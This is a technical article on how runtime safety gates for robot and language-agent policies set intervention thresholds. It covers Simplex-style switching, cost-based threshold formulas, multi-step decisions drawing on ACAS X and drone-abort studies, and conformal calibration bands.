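# Adaptive and Learned Intervention Thresholds for Robot Safety Gates

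## What a runtime safety gate is and what its threshold does

A runtime safety gate checks a robot's control program while the robot is working and can overrule it. The control program, called a policy, turns camera images, joint readings and other observations into movement commands. Many policies are now trained neural networks, and nobody can test in advance every situation in which they will have to act, so the gate adds protection during operation. It computes a risk score, which rises with the estimated chance of failure or harm, and compares it with a limit called the intervention threshold. The policy's commands go to the motors until the score exceeds the threshold. A fallback then takes over, which may mean stopping, backing away, running a simpler controller or calling a person.

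The threshold is usually a single number that engineers choose before deployment. It stays the same whether the gripper is crossing an empty table or carrying a knife past somebody's hand. Some researchers have proposed an adaptive threshold, which the gate recomputes during execution from the time, the situation, a remaining budget or past errors. Others train a rule that chooses directly between letting the policy act and intervening. How much either approach can improve on a well-chosen fixed threshold depends on what the threshold does inside the gate.

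### One control step

Many of the policies that researchers now put behind gates are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model built by further training a vision-language model on robot demonstrations. They also note that, in conditions unlike their training data, such models can hallucinate objects, judge space poorly, and state confidence that does not match their accuracy.

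At time $t$ the policy receives an observation $o_t$ and proposes an action $a_t$. The gate computes a risk score $r_t = R(o_t, a_t)$ and applies the threshold $\tau$:

$$
\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } r_t \le \tau \\ \text{fallback} & \text{if } r_t > \tau \end{cases}
$$

After the robot moves, its sensors deliver a new observation and the cycle repeats. Some designs reverse the scale. In *LEASH* (2026), a system of three gates around a robot planner, a high score means the proposal is safe, so a low score leads to rejection.

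The score is often older than the action it governs. *SafeLoop* (2026), a method that returns a robot arm to an earlier low-risk position, runs its control loop 20 times a second but computes the risk only about once a second, because the risk model is a large network. *HazardArena* (2026), a safety benchmark for VLA models, describes a similar wrapper in which a separate judge model produces a verdict roughly every 20 control steps, and each verdict applies until the next.

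Policies also add delay. Many VLA models issue an action chunk, which is several consecutive actions at once, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy processes a new image. The surroundings keep changing in the meantime. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a target can be right when computed but out of date by the time the robot acts on it. If a gate scores a chunk only once, at the start, its score can go out of date in the same way.

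### The Simplex architecture

The layout is older than VLA models. Control engineers know it as the Simplex architecture, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) puts its development twenty years earlier. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers first wanted it for trying out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller that carries no guarantee, a simple controller that can keep the system safe, and a monitor that switches between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switch as a formula. Let $x$ be the current state, $u_{\text{des}}$ the command that the untrusted controller wants, $u_{\text{b}}$ the backup's command, $\phi(x)$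 the predicted state one time interval after applying $u_{\text{des}}$, and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of safe states:

$$
u_{\text{act}}(x) = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}}(x) & \text{if } \phi(x) \in \mathcal{C} \\ u_{\text{b}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The backup controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep fighter aircraft from flying into the ground.

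When the monitor should switch to the backup controller depends on which states the backup can recover from. Nesti and colleagues tested their version on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor-driven rotating arm keeps upright. They estimated the backup controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it is certain to bring the pole back to balance. The monitor has to switch before the pole leaves this region, because after that the backup will probably fail too. For their second machine, a wheeled rover, they had no equations that covered the dangerous situations, so they set limits on speed and distance to obstacles instead.

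*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching conditions worked out in advance take little computation to check but become overcautious when the underlying certificates are restrictive. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during execution can replace advance verification of the backup controller. They also used neural networks to control simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, which did not collide.

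A gate on a VLA model usually keeps the Simplex layout but not most of the mathematics behind it. No one has equations that describe an environment like a cluttered kitchen, and there is rarely a trusted second controller to finish the task. A trained network's score therefore replaces the test of whether the state is in a set proven safe, and a threshold on that score replaces the set's boundary.

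### What a gate scores and how it responds

Gates differ in what they feed into the score. The simplest use only the current state. In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured what such a gate misses. They took simulated situations from a navigation task and a robot-arm task, generated 17 possible plans for each situation, and trained three equally large networks to rank the plans by danger. They scored the rankings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous plan scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance. With the state alone, AUROC was exactly 0.500, because every plan that starts from the same observation receives the same score. Adding the proposed actions raised it only to 0.547 and 0.527 on the two tasks. Running each plan through a world model first, a network that predicts what follows from an action, raised it to 0.791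 on both. A state-based gate can therefore warn that a situation is bad, but it cannot tell an action that makes things worse from one that gets the robot out.

Scoring whole plans also allows earlier intervention. Kim and colleagues propose a decision gate that screens plans for unsuitable intentions and an action gate that checks each motor command against physical limits, since a disturbance or slip can still make a sensible plan go wrong. *LEASH* adds a check just before the robot commits to an action, such as releasing an object from its gripper, because a release that was safe when the movement began may have become unsafe by then. Only its task gate, which screens the instruction, can end the task directly; the two later gates block an operation and leave the planner to find another.

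A gate's response matters as much as its score. The *HazardArena* wrapper replaces the robot's action with a zero-motion hold command, mainly before the robot commits to the dangerous part of the movement, because stopping later can be physically unstable. Kim and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which stopping is dangerous. A household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path, and a rule that rejects the plan would freeze the robot with the pan in its gripper.

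Milder responses leave part of the policy's action in place. The master's thesis *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) describes a gate that chooses among three responses at each control step. If the proposed action does not move the robot towards the nearest obstacle, the gate leaves it unchanged. If the collision risk is high and the clearance very small, a recovery controller takes over. In between, the gate searches near the proposed action for a less risky one, and uses it only if the estimated risk falls by a set margin. In the larger simulated maze, 63.3% of unguarded runs had a collision. Correction alone reduced this to 46.3%, takeover alone to 51.0%, and both together to 40.3%, while task success hardly changed. These results come from simulations with three random seeds, but they suggest that a gate limited to full takeover at one threshold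 misses some chances to intervene when a small correction would have been enough.

### Two errors and one threshold

A missed failure occurs when the execution goes wrong and the gate never acts. A false alarm occurs when the gate acts although the execution would have succeeded. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts both on recorded executions and defines the false-alarm rate as the share of successful executions with a warning. A warning at any time step of a failed execution counts as a detection, even if it comes too late to help, so the work also reports the time of the first warning. Operators care about the intervention rate too, which is the share of time steps in which the gate has taken over, rightly or wrongly.

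One threshold controls all of these. Let $M$ be the highest score during an execution of the policy on its own. Then

$$
\text{false-alarm rate} = P(M > \tau \mid \text{success}), \qquad \text{missed-failure rate} = P(M \le \tau \mid \text{failure}).
$$

Raising $\tau$ can only lower the first and raise the second, and lowering $\tau$ does the reverse. To reduce both, engineers need a score that better separates failures from successes.

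A detector whose scores separate failures from normal operation well can still have a poor threshold. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025), the detector for a cabling task ranked failures above normal operation almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. Its F1 scores, which reflect both missed failures and false alarms at one chosen threshold, were still low.

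A common method sets the threshold using successful executions. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sets it so that 5% of the successful episodes used for fitting would trigger an alarm, and requires three consecutive frames above it to filter out momentary spikes. When recorded failures are also available, engineers can weigh missed failures against false alarms. *SentryVLA* (2026) tries a range of thresholds on labelled executions and keeps the one with the best weighted balance of detections and false alarms.

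Either method of setting the threshold is unreliable with small samples. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) had only 20 successful runs per real-world task for setting a 5% threshold. With 20 runs, the threshold ends up at or near their highest score, and one unusual run can push it so high that the gate misses most failures. *VLA-FAIL* also identifies threshold choice as a major confounder in comparisons between detectors. *SAFECAST* (2026) therefore reports results in both a permissive and a conservative range, and gives the conservative range more weight on real robots, where a missed failure may be impossible to undo.

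### The trade in numbers: PushT

Deng and colleagues report in unusual detail what happens when the threshold $\tau$ changes. They tested their gate on PushT, a simulated task in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, and added a circular forbidden zone to the workspace. The policy proposes a plan, and the gate scores the predicted outcome of each five-step segment. If any segment scores above $\tau$, the gate searches a pool of 385 alternatives for plans whose segments all score at or below $\tau$, and picks the one closest to the original. If there is no such plan, the gate uses a preset fallback, either standing still or taking the candidate with the least estimated risk.

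They set the threshold at different percentiles of the scores of safe plans. A high percentile means a high threshold and few alarms.

| Threshold, as a percentile of safe plans' scores | Hazardous candidate plans caught | Safe proposed plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 98th | 3.51% | 0 of 242 |
| 95th | 96.42% (1,401 of 1,453) | 8 of 242 |
| 90th | 96.49% (1,402 of 1,453) | 17 of 242 |

The 3.51% catch rate that Deng and colleagues report at the 98th percentile is the same as the gate's miss rate at the 90th, where it missed 51 of the 1,453 hazardous plans. They do not comment on the match. It may be a coincidence, or a miss rate may have been entered in the wrong place, so the size of the jump between the first two rows is uncertain. The other two rows are unaffected. The lower of their two thresholds catches one more hazardous plan than the higher one and rejects nine more safe plans.

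The two columns also describe different plans. The hazardous plans are alternative candidates for the same test situations, while the 242 safe plans are ones the policy itself proposed. The policy proposed only four hazardous plans in those situations. With its threshold at the 95th percentile, the gate caught all four and also rejected eight safe plans. Two thirds of its alarms were therefore false, even though it rejected only 3.3% of the safe plans. A high share of false alarms is hard to avoid when failures are rare.

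In live runs, the 90th-percentile threshold prevented violations in six executions, but the safe arrival rate, the share of executions that reach the goal without any violation, fell by 1.30 percentage points. The rate fell because the gate uses $\tau$ both to raise alarms and to screen alternative plans, so a lower threshold raises more alarms and also rejects more of the alternatives. In 139 decisions, no plan in the pool was left. Standing still breaks no safety rule, but it uses up steps, and a PushT run ends after 50. In one example, the unguarded policy reached the goal safely in 22 steps, while the guarded policy, after a false alarm, used all 50 without reaching it.

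A related experiment by the same researchers ran 384 episodes with an existing threshold and 384 with a recalibrated one that raised more alarms. Violations fell from 41 to 34. Episodes that ran out of time without a violation rose from 25 to 38, and decisions to stand still rose from 4 to 39. Safe arrivals therefore dropped from 318 to 312. The 99% confidence interval for the change in the safe arrival rate runs from −5.21 to +0.52 percentage points, so the experiment does not establish a loss, but it gives no sign of a gain either. Which threshold is better also depends on how bad each kind of error is for the operator. The safe arrival rate treats a violation and a time-out as equally bad, but an operator with something fragile in the forbidden zone might accept 13 more time-outs for seven fewer violations.

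### Why the threshold might vary

A fixed threshold makes this trade the same way in every state the robot meets. One reason to vary the threshold is that the stakes differ. A 5% chance of dropping a hot pan calls for a different response than a 5% chance of dropping a sponge. In the hot-pan example, Kim and colleagues let the robot continue with a clearance of 1.0 m around the child, compared with 0.3 m where the only danger is a collision.

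The other reason is that the same score may indicate different risks in different states. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tested thresholds that compare each score with the scores of successful executions at the same time step, so a value that is normal at one step can trigger an alarm at another. These thresholds were more sensitive to events such as a failed grasp, but they also raised more false alarms when the policy did its subtasks in a different order. No type of threshold performed best throughout. In the study of assembly and cabling, thresholds tuned separately for each type of failure gave the best results, although the type of failure isn't known in advance when a robot is operating.

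A better score can remove the second reason. For instance, distance to the nearest obstacle overstates the danger when the robot is close but moving away. Chen and Nan dealt with this by adding the direction of motion to the gate's inputs, without changing any threshold. Differences in stakes, however, remain even when the score is a perfectly accurate probability of failure.

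## What the right threshold depends on

Whether a failure risk of 0.30 justifies stopping a robot depends on how much damage the failure would do, how much the stop would disrupt the task, and how dangerous stopping is. For a single decision, these quantities determine the best threshold exactly.

### One decision

Let $p$ be the probability of harm if the policy continues from the current state, and $q$ the probability of harm if the gate intervenes. Let $L$ be the cost of the harm and $k$ the cost of intervening, such as lost time, a reset or a person's attention. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the principle for classifiers: predict the class with the lowest expected cost. For a gate, the two options are to continue, which costs $pL$ on average, and to intervene, which costs $k + qL$. Intervening is cheaper when

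$$
pL > k + qL, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > q + \frac{k}{L}.
$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the best threshold for a risk score that equals $p$. The difference $pL - (k + qL)$ is the intervention value, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above that threshold. The formula assumes that harm is equally bad whether it follows from continuing or from intervening.

The table applies the rule to three made-up situations with $k = 1$, so one harm is as bad as $L$ interventions. The last two columns give the expected costs at a risk of 0.30.

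| Situation | $L$ | $q$ | Best threshold | Cost of continuing | Cost of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load, safe stop | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 6 | 2 |
| Valuable load, safe stop | 200 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 60 | 11 |
| Ordinary load, dangerous stop | 20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 6 | 13 |

At a risk of 0.30, the gate should intervene whenever the robot can stop safely, whatever it is carrying. It should let the policy continue when stopping is dangerous, as it might be for the robot with the hot pan.

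Making the harm ten times as severe changed the threshold by only 0.045, whereas making the stop dangerous changed it by 0.55. Once the harm is much worse than an intervention, $k/L$ is small and $q$ makes up most of the threshold. The severity of the harm has a large effect only when the harm and the intervention are comparably bad. With $q = 0.05$ and $L = 2$, for instance, the threshold is 0.55.

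The table also indicates how much loss a fixed threshold can cause. If engineers set the threshold at 0.10 everywhere, the gate decides wrongly with the valuable load only when the risk is between 0.055 and 0.10. With the dangerous stop, it decides wrongly when the risk is between 0.10 and 0.65, and at a risk of 0.30 each wrong decision adds 7 to the loss. If the robot rarely meets dangerous stops, or its risk scores rarely fall in these ranges, an adaptive threshold would improve little on the fixed one.

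### When a fixed threshold is already optimal

A fixed threshold is the best way to use a risk score when the score is calibrated and $q$, $k$ and $L$ do not vary between states. With a calibrated score, for example, 30% of the states that score 0.30 lead to harm if the policy continues. Under these conditions, engineers only need to compute the threshold, $q + k/L$, once.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) work out such a case for a language model that answers questions. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −0.5, a difference of 1.5. Intervening subtracts 0.10 from the score and, by assumption, always produces the right answer, so $q$ is zero. The best rule is to intervene whenever the probability of a wrong answer exceeds $0.10/1.5 = 1/15$, and no adaptive rule can improve on it.

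These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. Engineers need calibration to compute the threshold from costs, but any score that rises strictly with the true probability gives the same decisions once they find the matching cut-off by trial. The value of $q$ can also vary. If intervening always removes the same share $s$ of the risk, then $q = (1-s)p$, and the rule becomes $p > k/(sL)$, which is still a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold can fail when two states have the same risk but the fallback would work in only one of them.

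Even then, engineers can either vary the threshold or change the score, because comparing $p$ with a moving threshold $q + k/L$ gives the same decisions as comparing the intervention value with a fixed threshold of zero. An adaptive threshold is therefore one way to add information about the fallback and the costs, and a gate that already estimates the intervention value does not need one for a single decision.

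### Waiting one more step

Most gates decide whether to intervene many times during a task. If the gate lets the policy continue for one step, it can decide again with a new observation, which may be better than intervening now or leaving the policy to finish. But during that step, the robot may move into a state from which the fallback no longer works.

Let $s$ be the current state, including everything the gate has observed, and $h(s)$ the probability of harm during the next step if the policy continues. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest expected cost that any sequence of decisions can achieve from $s$ onwards, and $s'$ the next state if no harm occurs. Then

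$$
V(s) = \min\Big\{\underbrace{k + q(s)L}_{\text{intervene now}},\;\; \underbrace{h(s)L + (1-h(s))\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]}_{\text{wait one step}}\Big\}.
$$

Dynamic programming solves this equation backwards from task completion, where $V$ is zero, finding the best choice one step before the end, then two steps before, and so on.

The rule for a single decision compares intervening now with letting the policy finish. The gate can also wait one step and then choose well, which on average works at least as well as letting the policy finish, because the gate can still choose never to intervene. The rule therefore overstates the expected loss from not intervening now. If its probabilities are correct, its only possible mistake is to intervene too early.

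For the ordinary load with a safe stop, again at a risk of 0.30, intervening now has an expected cost of 2 and leaving the policy to finish has an expected cost of 6, so the gate should intervene under the single-decision rule. Waiting becomes a third option if the next camera image will settle whether the danger is real and nothing can go wrong before it arrives. In 70% of cases, the gate then doesn't need to intervene. In the other 30%, it intervenes at an expected cost of $1 + 20q'$, where $q'$ is the chance of harm after the delayed stop. If the stop is as safe as before, the expected cost of waiting is only $0.30 \times 2 = 0.6$. If the delay raises $q'$ to 0.60, the expected cost of waiting is 3.9, and the gate should intervene immediately. Waiting and intervening now have the same expected cost when $q'$ is about 0.28.

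Aviation already uses decisions computed in this way. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assigned a large penalty to collisions and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A program then worked backwards from the moment of collision and stored the expected result of each advisory for every combination of relative altitude, vertical speeds, previous advisory and time remaining.

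In a simplified version with only three choices (climb, descend or no advisory), the computed rule gives no advisory in two situations where a simple risk threshold would trigger an alert. The first is when two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude with some time left before they meet. It is then better to wait until it becomes clear whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. The second is in the last moments before some collisions, when neither climbing nor descending can prevent the impact. The risk is close to 1, but $p$ and $q$ are nearly equal, so intervening has too little benefit to justify its penalty.

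The older system, TCAS, issues alerts when the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance fall below set limits, with many hand-written rules for special cases. It produced more unnecessary alerts as air traffic grew denser. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), ACAS X improved on TCAS in both safety and alert rates, and the aviation standards body RTCA accepted it as the replacement in September 2018. The improvement is encouraging for computed thresholds, but ACAS X also accounts for uncertainty in the aircraft's positions, so alert timing cannot explain all of it.

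Sometimes even a moving threshold has the wrong form. Sun, Hu and Ye (2025), in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, study when a drone that may have a defect should abandon its mission. Its sensors give imperfect evidence of the defect, and it can still crash on the way back. Let $C_m$ be the cost of an unfinished mission, $C_s$ the cost of losing the drone, $\kappa(t)$ the probability that it fails within time $t$, $w$ the time it needs to return, and $\delta$ the time between decisions. Then

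$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{cost of aborting now} &= C_m + C_s\,\kappa(w),\\
\text{cost of waiting} &= (C_m + C_s)\,\kappa(\delta) + \text{expected cost of the best later decisions}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Sun and colleagues assume that a defective drone becomes increasingly likely to fail, and that returning never gets quicker as the mission goes on. Early in the mission, aborting is best whenever a defect is likely enough. Late in the mission, continuing can be best whatever the sensors show, because little of the mission remains. In between, aborting may be best only at intermediate risk. A drone that is about to fail would probably fail on the way home too, so aborting would give up the remaining chance of completing the mission and do little to save the drone.

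A gate that intervenes at every risk above its threshold cannot follow this rule, no matter how it adjusts the threshold, because the rule also requires an upper limit above which the gate does not intervene. The upper limit disappears if stopping takes no time. One threshold per time step may therefore be enough for a robot arm that can freeze safely at any moment, but a walking robot or a drone may need both limits.

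### What intervening achieves

ACAS X and the drone study both depend on a probability model of what happens after each action. Without such a model, engineers have to estimate the effect of intervening from trials. So far, most of the direct evidence on how much this matters comes from language agents, not robots. Language agents are language models that carry out tasks by issuing text commands, and their mistakes cause no physical damage.

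Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a critic model that predicted failures of such agents with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. Both responses rescued some tasks and ruined others. Let $r$ be the share of failing tasks that the interventions rescue and $d$ the share of successful tasks that they ruin. The failure rate with interventions is then $q = p(1-r) + (1-p)d$. If the interventions cost nothing in themselves, they help when $p > q$, which simplifies to

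$$
p > \frac{d}{r+d}.
$$

In a pilot on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, Vasudev and colleagues found $r$ to be about 12% and $d$ about 56% for one agent. Interventions could therefore help only if the agent failed on more than about 82% of tasks without them. It failed on 89%, and in the full test the best variant raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, another agent succeeded 64.0% of the time on its own and at most 38.5% with the critic. These averages over whole sets of tasks can help an operator decide whether to switch a gate on, but they do not show in which states it should act.

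Zhang and colleagues call a risk score sufficient for control if someone who knows only the score can pick the best action in every state. With two actions, the score must show whether the intervention value is positive or negative. A score fails if it is the same for a state where help would work and one where it would not.

Ordinary records cannot show how common such pairs are, because each run contains the result of only one choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed recorded ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point, checked that every step matched the original, and tried each available action from there. The agent could continue, hand the task to a built-in expert planner, or quit. Success scored 1 and failure scored -1, minus 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step, while quitting scored 0. They tried most branches only once, but when they repeated the trials five times at 72 points,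 the best action changed at only 4.2% of them.

From these results they measured regret, the average difference between the outcome of the best action and that of the action chosen. They then trained scores that differed only in their training target. Each used the same 26 inputs, the same type of predictor and the same procedure for choosing the two thresholds that separate the three actions. A score trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.513, compared with 0.094 for one trained to predict intervention utility, which is the outcome after a handoff with its costs deducted. Predicting in more detail what happens if the robot continues only reduced regret to 0.451, so the missing information was about the handoff.

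This is because handing over was best in 46% of the states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7 and quitting was best in 48%, with the two kinds of state mixed together across the whole range. Calibration could not separate them. For another score, the agent's own stated confidence, a standard correction reduced the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the regret unchanged, because it changed the scores without changing their order.

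But part of the gap came from poorly placed thresholds, which were chosen using only 4 to 20 validation points per run. When Zhang and colleagues used the test results to pick the best thresholds for a failure score, which no operator could do, the score's regret fell from 0.506 to 0.275. Well-chosen fixed thresholds would therefore recover much, but not all, of the loss. The better score also used fixed thresholds, so the experiment supports changing what the score predicts but does not directly test a threshold that moves.

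The advantage also depended on a capable helper. When the expert took only two or three steps and then stopped, scores trained on intervention utility did worse on average than the failure score. Only a gate that predicted the outcomes of both continuing and handing over still did better than the failure score. Many robot fallbacks are similarly brief, such as backing off a few centimetres before the policy resumes, so predicting both outcomes looks like the safer design for them.

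In a live test on 300 new tasks, with a stronger language model as the helper, a gate trained on the outcomes of the different actions handed over to the helper in 35% of episodes and succeeded in 45%. A gate based on failure risk handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The first gate clearly outperformed the second, but its average result after costs was 0.020, only slightly better than the −0.010 from quitting after the first step every time.

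The gains were also small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention was to have the same model answer again. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, where the 95% confidence interval for the reduction included zero. A rule for choosing when to retry can't help much if the second attempt is rarely better than the first.

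*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms and found that the chance of recovery likewise depends on the state and the intervention together. It also derived a break-even false-alarm rate for stopping and resetting.

### Who sets the costs

Trials can supply $p$ and $q$, but somebody has to choose $L$ and $k$. An operator can usually estimate $k$ from lost working time and staff costs. $L$ is harder to estimate because the damage may fall on a customer or passer-by who gains nothing from fewer interruptions and has no part in the decision. In ACAS X, the designers tune these values to balance safety against unnecessary advisories, so they are adjustable settings more than estimates of the damage a collision would cause.

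Even engineers who never discuss $L$ choose one implicitly when they set a threshold. Rearranging the formula gives

$$
L = \frac{k}{\tau - q}.
$$

With $q = 0.05$ and $k = 1$, a threshold of 0.25 is right only if one harm is as bad as five interventions. A burn to a child is much worse than that, so the threshold is too high in that case. Exact agreement on $L$ matters less when the harm is very severe. Doubling $L$ from 200 to 400 lowers the threshold only from 0.055 to 0.0525, so money spent on measuring $q$ would probably do more good than further argument about $L$.

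The chosen costs can also disable a gate unintentionally. If $k$ exceeds $(1-q)L$, the threshold is above 1 and the gate never intervenes. Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for their drone. If the cost of an unfinished mission is high enough relative to the cost of a lost drone, aborting is never optimal, whatever the sensors show. Testing a range of costs can show whether a conclusion depends on them. Zhang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of handoff cost and failure penalty on ALFWorld, and their gate had lower regret than the failure-based one in all of them.

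### Harm as a price or as a limit

Every rule so far allows harm to be traded against interventions. With $L = 20$ and $k = 1$, the gate allows one more harm if that avoids more than 20 interventions. This may be reasonable for broken cups, but many people would reject it for injuries, because enough small time savings could outweigh a serious injury.

The alternative is to set a limit on harm to people and then keep the cost of interventions as low as the limit allows. If the limit applies to the average over many separate decisions, the best rule has the same form as before:

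$$
p > q + \frac{k}{\lambda}.
$$

Here $\lambda$ replaces $L$. Its value is whatever keeps average harm within the limit, rather than a number someone chooses directly, and it rises when the limit becomes stricter. If the robot moves to a more dangerous workplace, a fixed price leaves the threshold unchanged and injuries rise. Under a limit, the threshold has to fall until injuries are back within it, so the robot stops more often. An operator can also use both, with a price on property damage and a limit on injuries.

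A limit can instead apply to each decision separately. Suppose the robot may never take an action with more than a 0.10 chance of injuring someone. If continuing carries a risk of 0.30 and a safe stop is available, the gate must intervene, however disruptive the interruption is. But if stopping carries a risk of 0.60, both options break the limit, and the operator needs another rule for choosing between them.

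Setting $L$ very high avoids this deadlock. As $L$ grows, the threshold falls towards $q$, so the gate intervenes whenever intervening reduces the risk at all and otherwise lets the robot continue. ACAS X uses large penalties similarly. When one aircraft sends another "Do Not Climb", the receiving system adds a large penalty to every advisory that conflicts with the message. This almost prohibits those advisories, but the system can still rank the remaining options if all of them are bad.

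A high penalty on risk can make the gate stop for every slight reduction in risk, which may leave the robot unable to work. Neither a penalty nor a limit on risk makes a dangerous stop safe, so if a robot keeps reaching states where both continuing and stopping are likely to hurt someone, the gate has to act earlier, while the robot can still stop safely.

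## Thresholds calibrated for each moment of a task

Engineers can compute a threshold from costs only if the risk score is a probability, and most robot risk scores are not. They measure how unfamiliar a camera image is or how widely a policy's proposed actions scatter, in units that mean nothing by themselves, so engineers have to set the threshold from recorded executions. The normal level of these scores also tends to change while the robot works, which makes it hard to choose a single threshold.

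### Why a normal score drifts

Suppose a robot's successful executions score about 2 while the arm approaches an object and about 8 while it grasps, give or take 1. A fixed threshold has to be above 9 to avoid false alarms during the grasp. If the score rises to 7 during an approach, the gate does nothing, even though the rise is five times the usual variation. A threshold of 4 would catch the rise but also cause an alarm in every grasp.

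Some of the drift comes from the task and some from how the score is computed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* describes FIPER, a gate with two scores. One rises when an observation differs from those in successful executions, and the other rises when repeated samples of the policy's next actions vary widely. FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps. At the start there are few steps to add, so the sums are small even if something is already wrong. The best windows were 25 and 50 steps long, but chair-pushing executions lasted at most 22 steps, so the sums for that task grew from start to finish.

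One version of *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector that uses the internal activations of a VLA model, has the same property. It adds a number between 0 and 1 to its score at every step, so the score never falls, even when the task is going well. A fixed threshold on a running total is too loose early, when a failing execution has had little time to build up a high score, and too strict late, when a slow but successful execution can cross it.

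### Ranking successful executions

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold from the ranks of recorded scores, without assuming anything about the shape of their distribution. In its simplest form it produces a fixed threshold. Engineers record $n$ successful executions as a calibration set, note the highest score $M_i$ in each, and sort these values from lowest to highest. If they want a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the value at rank

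$$
\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,
$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 executions and $\alpha = 5\%$, it is the 95th value. A new successful execution from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among the recorded ones, and it exceeds the threshold only in the top five.

The formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. At $\alpha = 5\%$, engineers need at least 19 successful executions, and with exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of executions, so no finite threshold provides the guarantee.

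### From one value to a band

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a threshold that changes over time. Its system, FAIL-Detect, monitors policies learned from human demonstrations. It builds the threshold, called a conformal band, in five steps that SAFE and FIPER also use.

1. Record successful executions and split them into two groups.
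2. Average the first group's scores at each time $t$ to get the normal course of the score, $\mu(t)$.
3. Choose a scale $\sigma(t)$, which is either constant or larger at times when the first group's scores vary more.
4. For each execution $i$ in the second group, with scores $r_i(t)$, find the largest deviation above the normal course:

$$
D_i = \max_t \frac{r_i(t) - \mu(t)}{\sigma(t)} .
$$

5. Sort these deviations, take the value $c$ at the rank that $\alpha$ requires, and set the threshold to

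$$
\tau(t) = \mu(t) + c\,\sigma(t) .
$$

The maximum in step 4 reduces each execution to one number, so a single ranking covers every time step. If a new execution's largest deviation is at most $c$, its score never exceeds the threshold. In the made-up example, with a constant scale and $c\,\sigma = 1.5$, the threshold is 3.5 during the approach and 9.5 during the grasp, so the gate would now respond to a score of 7 during the approach.

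### What the guarantee covers

For a new successful execution from the same distribution as the calibration set,

$$
P\big(r(t) > \tau(t) \text{ at any time } t\big) \le \alpha .
$$

The bound limits only false alarms, so a gate that never raises an alarm satisfies it while missing every failure. Because FIPER and FAIL-Detect calibrate without recorded failures, they have no data to derive a matching bound on missed failures.

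The bound also applies to each execution separately. If a robot completes 200 successful executions a day at $\alpha = 5\%$, the guarantee allows an average of ten false alarms a day. The bound is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have recorded, but an operator has only one. If the threshold is set to the highest value from 19 calibration executions, the false-alarm rate averages at most 5%, but there is about a 14% chance that a particular set produces a rate above 10%.

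Finally, the calibration executions must be separate from those used to train the score, because a network tends to give lower scores to data it has already seen. FIPER trains one of its scores on the same executions that set the threshold, to avoid collecting a second set. This worked well in its experiments, but the guarantee does not strictly apply to those experiments.

### A separate threshold at each time

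Engineers could also skip the maximum and set a threshold separately at each time step, for example at the level that 95% of the recorded scores at that step stay below. This is simpler than the band and usually gives lower thresholds, but it lacks the guarantee. A successful execution now has a 5% chance of a false alarm at every step. Over 20 independent steps, the chance of at least one is

$$
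1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\% .
$$

Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the chance of at least one false alarm during an execution tends to be lower than if the steps were independent, but it isn't guaranteed to stay at 5%. Limiting it to 5% over 20 independent steps would require a false-alarm chance of only 0.26% at each step, and setting thresholds that precisely would take about 390 successful executions.

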